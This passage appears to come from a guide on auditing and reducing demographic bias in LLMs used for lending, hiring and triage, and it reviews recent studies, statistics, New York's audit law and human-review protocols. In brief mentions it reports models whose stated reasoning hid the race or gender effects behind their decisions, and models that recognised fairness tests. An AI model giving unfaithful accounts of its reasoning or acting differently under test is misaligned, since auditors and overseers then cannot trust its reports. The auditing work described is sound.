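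The assistant that makes no mistakes has the worst impact ratio. The third assistant has a better ratio despite making many mistakes, because errors spread evenly over both groups bring the two groups' rates closer. Deciding by coin toss would give an expected ratio of about 1.

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict. As Young and Matthews report, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when groups differ in their underlying rates, criteria like these cannot all be met except in degenerate cases. The bank must therefore decide which inequality matters most for payment relief. Inequality in wrong refusals seems the most serious, since a wrong refusal can lead to someone losing their home.

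All of this assumes the underlying rates are sound. Young and Matthews cite a widely used American healthcare algorithm that measured illness by past spending on care, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. If the bank defines "qualified" by a record that already disadvantages group B, equal error rates will hide the problem.

### The impact ratio and chance

American agencies that enforce employment law have long used the four-fifths rule to identify unequal outcomes. Under this rule, they generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission itself calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

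The bank's ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, which falls short. A gap that size could still be luck if the groups are small, so the bank also needs a significance test. With *p* as the rate for both groups combined and *n* as the number of people in each group:

z = (rate in A − rate in B) ÷ √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × 2 ÷ *n*)

With 100 borrowers in each group, z is about 2.1, above the usual cut-off of 1.96. If the true rates were equal, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in 20. With 40 borrowers in each group, the ratio is still 0.75 but z is only about 1.3. At the same level of bias, a bank that tests fewer borrowers is therefore more likely to report "no significant difference".

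Large samples have the opposite problem. With 10,000 borrowers in each group and rates of 60% and 58%, z is about 2.9, but the ratio is 0.97, which passes easily. The ratio also depends on which outcome the bank counts. If it approves 97% of one group and 94% of another, the ratio of approvals is 0.97, yet the second group is refused at twice the rate.

### Paired inputs and live decisions

To test for unequal treatment, an auditor runs the same file twice and changes only the name or the stated group. Pairs with the same result cancel out, so the test looks only at the others. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use a standard formula called McNemar's test, in which *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that favour each side:

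χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose the bank runs 200 files, each in two versions. The assistant recommends relief only for the group A version in 18 pairs and only for the group B version in 6. The gap is 6 percentage points and χ² is about 5.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two separate groups of 200 borrowers with rates of 55% and 49% would show the same gap, but z would be only 1.2, which is not significant.

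Because an LLM's answers vary between runs, the auditor should also rerun some files unaltered. Young and Matthews did this with Gemini-3-Flash and got a different answer 0.4% of the time, compared with 11.7% when they changed the patient's gender and name.

Paired tests miss rules that treat both versions alike but still exclude one group more often. If the assistant requires payslips, it will turn away self-employed borrowers whatever their names, and self-employment may be more common in group B. An audit of live decisions would show the resulting gap but could not separate the effect of the payslip rule from that of real differences in need, so the bank needs both tests.

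### Hiring: small gaps that have changed direction

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American job postings. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment found a gap of 1.6 points among large American employers.

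Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. The results for OpenAI's models fit that explanation, but the evidence for the early end of the trend comes from a single model.

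A more recent audit found even less evidence of bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 pairs of first and last names on 12 profiles in each field and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

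The design of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit affected its results. Moving a candidate to the top of a list improved the candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured on rankings. When candidates were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them as equal. Asked about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also ranked candidates as equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But this kind of test yields no information about rankings, so Vohra and Ravikiran had to disguise the comparison among candidates of varying quality to learn anything.

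The two studies' results also differed for one model. Qwen3.5-397B significantly favoured Black names in the first study but was among the five models with no significant pooled effect in the second. The first study used far more pairs, so it could detect smaller gaps, and the materials also differed. An employer can reasonably conclude that names alone now have small effects on most large models, but not that they have no effect on its own screening tool.

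### Lending: equal decisions with unequal reasons

Mortgage tests that used neighbourhoods instead of names found much larger gaps. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real applications that American lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model received every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same.

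Three of the four models refused the original version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Llama-3.1-8B on Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the others. The impact ratio, based on approvals, is about 0.69.

Several features of the test by Agarwal and colleagues may explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found no such effect in lending. The prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, which is a stronger signal than a name. They also left out credit scores, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not use the chat format that most of them were trained on. The results are a warning about using small models to assess applications with little credit information, but they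 are a poor estimate of how a large model would behave at a bank.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at almost the same rate and would have passed most audits, but it gave different reasons. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it refused in both versions, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the mostly white versions. An applicant can respond to "insufficient cash" but not to "Other", and American credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons. A finance-trained model cited credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

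The bank should compare the assistant's explanations as well as its recommendations, because staff who read "income unverified" in a borrower's file may refuse relief even if the assistant made no clear recommendation.

### Medicine: several kinds of inequality at once

Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, changing only the patient's gender and an invented first name. Five models rated how urgently each patient needed care. They gave the two versions different ratings in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

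A high rate of changed answers doesn't necessarily mean a model disadvantages one sex. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer most often, but the changes went in both directions and slightly disadvantaged men. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent than the man 2.15 times as often as the reverse. Yet its ratings matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for both sexes, so a hospital that checked only calibration would have missed the problem.

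An earlier study, described in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), varied more than gender. Researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models also recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others.

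Paired tests like these assume that the changed detail should not matter. That assumption is safe when testing whether a patient's income affects the decision that they need a scan. It is less safe for homelessness, which may affect whether a patient can follow a treatment at home. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases from their paired analysis because the condition was linked to the patient's sex.

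A result of "no significant difference" can also be weak evidence that a tool is unbiased. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 960 replies from OpenAI's consumer health tool. The tool underestimated urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference was not significant, but the data were consistent with anything from about 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. The paper still describes the tool as showing resistance to demographic bias, but the range is too wide to support that claim.

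The statistical method also affects whether a test finds bias. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a study of 25,380 dental X-ray assessments, the effects of patient sex on Gemini 2.5 Flash's output were significant only when the analysis accounted for repeated use of the same images. With so many assessments, even tiny effects were detectable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's outlook better by 0.043 points on a five-point scale, a difference unlikely to change anyone's treatment.

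### What is harder with generative systems

Much of what the bank's assistant produces is free text rather than a number like a credit score. The assistant could recommend relief equally often for both groups and still explain the options fully to one and curtly to the other. To test this, the bank could run paired questions and have reviewers record, without seeing the borrower's group, whether each reply mentions the three-month pause, gives the complaints procedure and offers a phone number. The bank can then compare how often each item appears in replies to each group. Tone is harder to compare because reviewers may disagree about what counts as cold.

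An average can hide differences in how a model treats individual candidates. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly one million résumé summaries by four models. When the candidate's name changed, the facts stayed largely stable but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly in the extreme cases. This variation made decisions unstable in both directions when another LLM used the summaries to simulate hiring. The gains and losses could largely cancel out in an impact ratio, even though some candidates had been rejected in the simulation because of their names.

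Prompts and models also keep changing, and each change makes the last test less relevant. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two rewordings of their hiring instructions and found no real effect. Their raw figures had first suggested a shift of 0.32 points against Black names on a five-point scale, but the two groups of names had appeared on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the shift fell to 0.01. A bank that retests after every update could easily be misled in the same way if it draws a new sample of files each time.

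Most banks also don't know every customer's ethnicity. Gerchick and colleagues show how to calculate the effect of such gaps by assuming that everyone with missing data belongs to one group:

- lowest possible rate = known favourable decisions ÷ (known members + missing people)
- highest possible rate = (known favourable decisions + missing people) ÷ (known members + missing people)

If 20 borrowers are missing from the bank's data, group B's rate could be anywhere from 45 ÷ 120 (37.5%) to 65 ÷ 120 (54.2%). Group A's rate is 60%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.90. Readers of the published audit can't narrow that range, but the bank can, because it knows what the assistant recommended for those 20 people.

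### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Neither this law nor Article 10 of the EU's AI Act limits how large the differences between groups can be.

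For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

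The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but these have little effect if nobody detects the violations.

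That may be changing. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new data analysis division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

The published audits have weaknesses that stricter enforcement would not fix. Of the 116 audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Auditors may use test data when real data is scarce, and they may pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. At least one audit used a random number function to generate applicants' scores, so it did not measure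 how the real tool scores people.

Even the required measure can miss bias. For tools that give candidates a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose two groups of 100 candidates each have 50 people above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 from one group and 4 from the other. The audit would show a perfect ratio of 1, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.25.

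### Whether passing an audit shows that a system is fair

Employers and vendors often present an audit as proof that a tool is fair. The argument is that an independent expert has measured how the tool treats different groups and found no serious gap, which would have appeared if the tool were unfair.

That follows only if the audit measured the right kind of unfairness, had enough data to find it, and tested the system people actually use. The studies above include a failure of each kind. Mistral-7B's refusals were nearly equal, but its reasons were not. The ChatGPT Health test had too little data to rule out a 14-point gap. A pooled audit can omit all of an employer's own decisions. New York's rules also let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that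 awarded "passed" verdicts even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

A good audit can still support a narrower conclusion, such as "any gap of this kind is probably below this size, for this model and prompt", which is much more useful to a regulator than "passed". By adding more data, Vohra and Ravikiran showed that any penalty for Black candidates in their disguised hiring rankings was probably smaller than 0.052 places. In lending and triage, they could not rule out a penalty of the size they were looking for, and they warn against treating their results as a certificate of fairness.

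Failing an audit doesn't prove unfairness either. With 100 borrowers in each group, the bank's ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths and unlikely to be chance, but an assistant that made no mistakes could still produce it. Experienced staff could review all 200 files without seeing which group each borrower belongs to, and decide who qualified. If they find 60 qualified borrowers in group A and 45 in group B, the bank should check whether the assistant picked the same people, and then whether its criteria for relief are fair. If they find 60 in each group, the assistant has wrongly refused at least 15 people in group B.

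## What reduces bias

Once the bank knows that its assistant wrongly refuses borrowers in group B, it can intervene at several points between the borrower's file and the final decision. A deployer that rents its LLM usually can't change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so it can't use some of the methods.

| Intervention | What it changes | Who can apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
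| Masking | The file the model reads | Any deployer | Loses information that may matter |
| Instructions | The prompt | Any deployer | Little to add, but needs careful testing |
| Examples and fine-tuning | The prompt or the weights | Any deployer for examples; fine-tuning needs access to the weights or a provider's tuning service | Data, computing and retesting |
| Internal editing | The model's calculations as it runs | Organisations that run an open model themselves | Specialist skills and some loss of ability |
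| Adjusting outputs | Scores, cut-offs or shortlists | Any deployer whose system produces a score | More errors of another kind, and legal risk |
| Removing the model | Who or what decides | Any deployer | Slower or less flexible decisions |

### Masking group information

Masking software removes names, pronouns and similar details from a file before the model processes it. It helps most when the bias comes from an obvious label. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real American mortgage applications in versions that differed only in the applicant's race and credit score. When race was stated, the model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Lowering a white applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same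 effect. The model also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

Weaker clues produced smaller gaps. When a distinctive name was the only clue to race, the approval gap was 1.3 points and the interest gap was 0.10 points. When the only clue was a city with many or few Black residents, the approval gap was not significant, but an interest gap of 0.06 points remained. Deleting the race field would therefore remove most of the disparity, and deleting names would remove more.

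*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) put male and female names on 60 Japanese-language résumés. Five models scored the female versions an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and masking the names almost eliminated the gap in the four models that could be compared. The design guaranteed that result, because the two versions were identical without the names. The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused to assess 42% of the masked résumés, apparently because the name placeholder triggered its safety filter.

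Real résumés contain clues to ethnicity and gender besides names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore to résumés without names. Gemini 3 Flash could identify a candidate's ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, and activities and hobbies helped it infer gender. Across 18 models, the versions associated with Chinese men tended to rank highest and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates lowest, although the qualifications were the same. An employer could delete hobbies with little harm, but deleting languages would hurt applicants for jobs that need them.

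In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that five models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for male versions of the same résumés. In a smaller test, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Replacing words such as "empathetic" with words such as "decisive" raised the estimate in every case, so masking names would have left part of the gap.

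In medicine, masking can remove information a doctor needs. A model that doesn't know a patient's sex may overlook pregnancy as a cause of abdominal pain. But a medical formula may also include a characteristic it shouldn't. In 2021, American kidney specialists recommended a formula that still uses sex but drops race. Including race had made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result. A hospital needs to decide which characteristics to mask for each task. It could show the model a patient's sex for a diagnosis but hide it when ranking people on a waiting list.

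### Instructions in the prompt

A developer can instruct a model to disregard information that remains in the prompt. When Bowen and colleagues added "You should use no bias in making this decision" to their mortgage prompt, the racial gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60%, from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law had less effect, reducing the approval gap by about 70% and the interest gap by about 30%. These are large effects for a single sentence, but the researchers tested the instructions on only one 2024 model, with a short prompt that stated the applicant's race.

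The 2026 tests are less encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions in their mortgage audit of small open models, which compared mostly minority neighbourhoods with mostly white ones:

- An instruction to ignore neighbourhood data cut Llama-3.1-8B's average refusal gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 4.1 to 4.6.
- A request to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the Llama model's gap to 14.1 points.
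- A general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised the Qwen model's gap to 6.8 points.

The general instruction also made the models' reasons vaguer. They cited "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 35 of 60 comparisons with the instruction, up from 20 without it. The unusual chat format may have changed how the models responded to the instructions, so a bank's own model may behave differently.

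Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, to disregard the candidate's name and gender. The average gap fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one wording, but *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that no prompting strategy it tested consistently stopped models from carrying their biases into prompted tasks. In Tan and colleagues' tests, asking models for reasons slightly increased the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups, with mixed effects on individual models.

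### Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that an anti-bias instruction can pass a simple test and fail in conditions closer to real hiring. They gave three commercial models and four open ones résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each prompt contained one of four instructions, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

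With a simple prompt, racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero or below 2 points. The researchers then added details that an employer might well include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. The gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6 to 9 points.

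Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Across the study, average gaps reached 12 points, and some instructions produced gaps of up to 15. Any bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

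The bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

Every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, so the study didn't measure how large the gaps would have been without one. It does show that deployers must test an instruction inside the full prompt they will use. The bank assistant's prompt, for example, may include a long policy, a customer's history and a target for the number of relief cases, and any of these could change the instruction's effect.

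### Examples and fine-tuning

A deployer can put sample cases with fair answers in the prompt, or fine-tune the model by continuing its training on chosen examples. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people and applied them through examples, fine-tuning and guided revision, in which a model reconsiders its own answer. Revision alone and revision combined with fine-tuning had the two best average rankings in a comparison with eleven existing methods. At best, average bias was 2% while accuracy on reasoning tests was 90%.

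Revision appeals to deployers because it doesn't require access to the model's weights, although each decision takes longer and uses more computing power. The researchers measured bias on standard benchmarks, so a bank would still have to test the method on loan or relief decisions.

Reducing one bias can make another worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods on ten models and found that targeting one category, such as gender, often affected others, such as race or religion. A method can also overcorrect and create the opposite bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model to unlearn stereotypes, with safeguards against overcorrection.

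Fine-tuning can also introduce bias. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) made a model consistently biased in mortgage decisions by tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer. They did this deliberately, but the small size of the change is a good reason to retest after any fine-tuning. Specialist training doesn't guarantee fairness either. The finance-trained version of Llama in Agarwal and colleagues' audit still had an average refusal gap of 8.8 points.

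### Editing a model's internal representations

As an LLM reads a file, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read. Karvonen and Marks edited these numbers in the four open models:

1. They ran the model on invented cases that signalled different races or genders, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They used the difference between the two averages, after scaling, to find the direction *u* that separates the groups.
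3. They calculated *b*, the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. While the model assessed real résumés, they moved every activation *v* to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The term v · u measures how far an activation lies along the direction. If the group averages are 4 and 10, then *b* is 7, and the edit sets every activation to 7 along that direction, whatever name is on the résumé. The rest of the activation doesn't change.

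The edit reduced gaps to below 1 point in most realistic tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. When the only clue to race was a college, the unedited models favoured candidates connected with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those connected with Georgetown or Emory. The edit, which the researchers had derived from other data, reduced this bias too, so it may help with clues that masking would miss.

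The edits had modest side effects on most models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and average acceptance rates in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. But the tests used no detailed job descriptions and compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three open models and found that changing one often changed others, though the researchers could forecast many of these effects. Their method pushes activations in a chosen direction, while the edits described here move them to a midpoint, so the size of the risk may differ.

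The main obstacle for deployers is access to the model's internals. A bank that uses an LLM through a provider's service can't edit the model's activations, and switching to an open model that it can edit may mean accepting a weaker one.

Tripathy and Buckmann used a similar technique to look for hidden bias. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially distinctive names, and found no bias in its decisions. But the difference between the groups grew from layer to layer inside the model. When the researchers amplified that difference at certain layers, almost all the decisions they targeted flipped.

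They conclude that auditors should examine a model's internals as well as its outputs. The evidence for danger in ordinary use is weaker, because even the smallest push they applied was five times the average difference between the groups. A more worrying finding for deployers is that a second LLM could rewrite the prompt until the model became biased against Black applicants, without ever asking for a biased decision. An innocent-looking prompt change might do the same by accident.

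### Adjusting scores and cut-offs

A deployer can also change how it uses the model's results without changing the model. Suppose the assistant scores borrowers out of 100 and recommends relief for those who score 70 or above. In each of two groups, A and B, 60 of 100 borrowers qualify, but the assistant scores many in group B too low because they are self-employed and have no payslips.

| Cut-off | Qualified borrowers refused in A | Qualified borrowers refused in B | Unqualified borrowers recommended, both groups |
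|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for everyone | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| 60 for everyone | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 70 for A, 60 for B | 6 | 6 | 14 |

Lowering the cut-off for everyone reduces the gap in wrong refusals from 12 to 4, but 12 more unqualified borrowers get a recommendation. Separate cut-offs for each group close the gap, but a borrower with a score of 65 would then get relief in group B and a refusal in group A.

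Separate cut-offs may also be illegal. As Bowen and colleagues note, American lenders collect data on protected groups for later analysis but may not use it in lending decisions. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. In the EU, even where Article 4a permits an organisation to use sensitive data, discrimination law may still prohibit it from treating two people differently.

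The bank takes less risk if it uses group data to find the faulty criterion and then changes that criterion for everyone. Here it could accept bank statements instead of payslips. That would correct the scores of self-employed borrowers in both groups, and the assistant would not need data on which group a borrower belongs to.

Employers could also treat scores within a few points of each other as equal and shortlist more people, then test whether this narrows the gaps. The adjustment itself doesn't require group data. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, all 41 résumés for each job were equally qualified and should have tied for the top score, but on average a group had a top-scoring résumé in only about 30% of jobs. Tiny differences in score can therefore decide who gets onto a shortlist.

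### Taking the model out of the decision

The bank could use the LLM only to read documents and draft letters, and let fixed rules or staff decide who gets relief. This might lose little accuracy, since Tripathy and Buckmann report that LLMs typically do worse than established credit models on structured data, such as tables of income and debt. But they also warn that an LLM's bias can pass into the final decision if another model relies on information the LLM extracted.

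Removing the LLM doesn't make outcomes equal. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that automated underwriting systems that aren't given applicants' race still approve minority applicants less often. Human decisions can also be biased. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries that found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring. Removing the LLM makes the most sense when its bias is large, simpler corrections have failed, and the bank has evidence that the replacement is fairer.

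### Corrections that reverse the bias

Correcting a bias requires knowing which group it favours, and that can change with the task. Most of the newer models in the audit by Gao and colleagues favoured women for interviews, while Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men. An instruction to favour women might therefore narrow the gap in salary estimates but widen the one in interviews.

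It is uncertain why the bias in hiring reversed. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's company description had prompted the models to favour Black and female candidates, but when they removed the phrases, the bias remained about as large. The way developers train the models may be responsible, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but neither study isolates its effect.

A deployer should therefore aim for neutrality and measure gaps in both directions. Bowen and colleagues' instruction and the midpoint edit both fit the aim of neutrality, since neither names a group to favour.

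### Whether to equalise outcomes

The bank may correct every error it can find and still see that 60% of group A and 45% of group B qualify for relief. People disagree about whether it should then close the gap.

The best argument against doing so is that two borrowers with the same finances should get the same answer. Someone refused because of their group has a real grievance, whatever the group averages are. Gao and colleagues apply this principle to hiring and argue that a screener that favours any group fails to treat applicants equally. In lending, ignoring real differences in risk can also hurt the people it is meant to help, because a borrower who can't repay may lose their home. The Philadelphia paper found that observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in mortgage refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained.

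The best argument for equalising outcomes is that the criteria carry past discrimination forward. Savings, credit history and neighbourhood partly reflect how earlier lenders and employers treated a person's family. Showing statistically which factors produced a gap doesn't make those factors fair. The healthcare algorithm based on past spending, for example, applied one rule to everyone and still put Black patients at a disadvantage. On this view, equalising outcomes corrects for distorted criteria.

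The healthcare case strongly supports better measurement, but its support for equal rates is weaker. Replacing a wrong criterion serves both principles, but when the criterion is right and the groups' circumstances differ, equal rates require different standards for similar people. The bank should therefore try to equalise wrong refusals, and drop any criterion that widens the gap without helping to predict whether relief will work. It can address the remaining difference outside the decision, for instance by offering earlier contact and debt advice to borrowers who don't qualify. Supporters of equal outcomes could fairly object that this leaves much of the old disadvantage in place, but a bank's relief rules can repair only a small part of it.

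### What to recheck after an update

A new model, a reworded prompt or a different masking tool can undo a correction. The bank should run the old and new versions on the same files and check:

- **The full working prompt.** Karvonen and Marks's results show that a shortened test prompt can hide a large bias.
- **Every output.** Recommendations, scores, amounts and reasons can each show a different gap.
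- **Refusals to answer.** In Bowen and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Opus gave usable answers for nearly all white applicants but only 74% of Black ones. An audit that counted only completed answers would miss this.
- **What masking leaves behind.** The bank can ask the new model to guess each borrower's group from the masked file. Good guesses mean that clues remain, though not necessarily that they affect decisions.
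- **Other groups and other biases.** A fix for gender may have changed results by ethnicity or age. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) offers an automated search for biases that nobody thought to list.
- **The test itself.** *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that tests which forced a model to choose between two résumés produced a false selection-rate ratio of 0.39, because of format and position. The bank should allow ties and swap the order.
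- **Internal edits.** The bank must recalculate the directions and midpoints for a new model, because they come from the old model's activations.

The bank should also run the new version without the correction, to see whether it still needs one. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap. A correction that pushed GPT-3.5-turbo towards Black candidates would have made GPT-4o-mini's bias worse.

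## Human review and the power to intervene

Corrections to a model can fail or stop working after an update, so the bank also needs people who can catch a bad recommendation. Suppose its assistant passes 2,000 of its 100,000 daily messages to staff, including those about refunds above £100, those where it recommends refusing payment relief, and those from customers who may be in distress. Staff can protect these customers only if they see the case in time, notice when the assistant is wrong, and can change the outcome.

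### Five forms of human review

| Form | Example at the bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Staff confirm every refund before the money moves | Uses the most staff time, and approving can become a habit |
| Approval above a threshold | Staff confirm only refunds above £100 | Errors below the threshold go through |
| Live supervision | A supervisor watches conversations and can take one over | The agent may act faster than the supervisor can read |
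| Review afterwards | Staff check a sample of yesterday's refunds | The harm has already happened |
| Appeal | A borrower asks a person to reconsider a refusal | Helps only people who complain |

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England doubts that people can approve every action an agent takes. Requiring human review only past a set threshold reduces the work. The threshold can be a sum of money or some other measure, and one of IMDA's examples is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

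Live supervision suits slow conversations better than fast payments. If the assistant pays 20 refunds a minute, a supervisor has three seconds to judge each one. Checking a sample afterwards gives staff more time for each one but may take days to reveal a problem. If 1% of refunds are wrong and staff check 50 a day, they have about a 40% chance of seeing a wrong one each day and about a 92% chance within five days.

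An appeal can bring in facts that were not available when the decision was made, such as a borrower's explanation of why a payslip is missing. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest some fully automated decisions. But borrowers in serious difficulty may be too tired or ashamed to appeal, so a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the refusals were right.

Most deployers will need several forms of human review. In a case study for IMDA, the recruitment software company X0PA keeps human approval for shortlisting and final selection, while AI agents do other parts of the work. Bank staff could approve large refunds and all refusals of relief in advance and review a sample of the other decisions afterwards, and anyone could appeal.

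### An intervention protocol

A protocol sets out what happens from the moment a case needs a person. The bank might use these two:

| Step | Refund of £300 | Recommended refusal of payment relief |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The amount exceeds £100 | Every recommended refusal |
| What the reviewer sees | The disputed charge, the ledger entry and any earlier refunds | The borrower's message, income, arrears and the relevant policy, then the recommendation |
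| Permitted responses | Approve, change the amount, reject or ask for evidence | Grant, refuse, ask for evidence, take over the conversation or pass it to a specialist |
| Time limit | Four working hours | One working day |
| If nobody answers | No payment, and the case moves to a second team | No refusal, a pause in debt collection, and the case moves to a manager |
| Record | Proposal, evidence shown, reviewer, decision, reason and times | The same, plus the reviewer's view before seeing the recommendation |

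IMDA suggests triggering human review for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and lets users add their own triggers. Software should apply these triggers wherever it can, because an assistant that decides for itself which cases are difficult will not send a reviewer the ones it has misunderstood.

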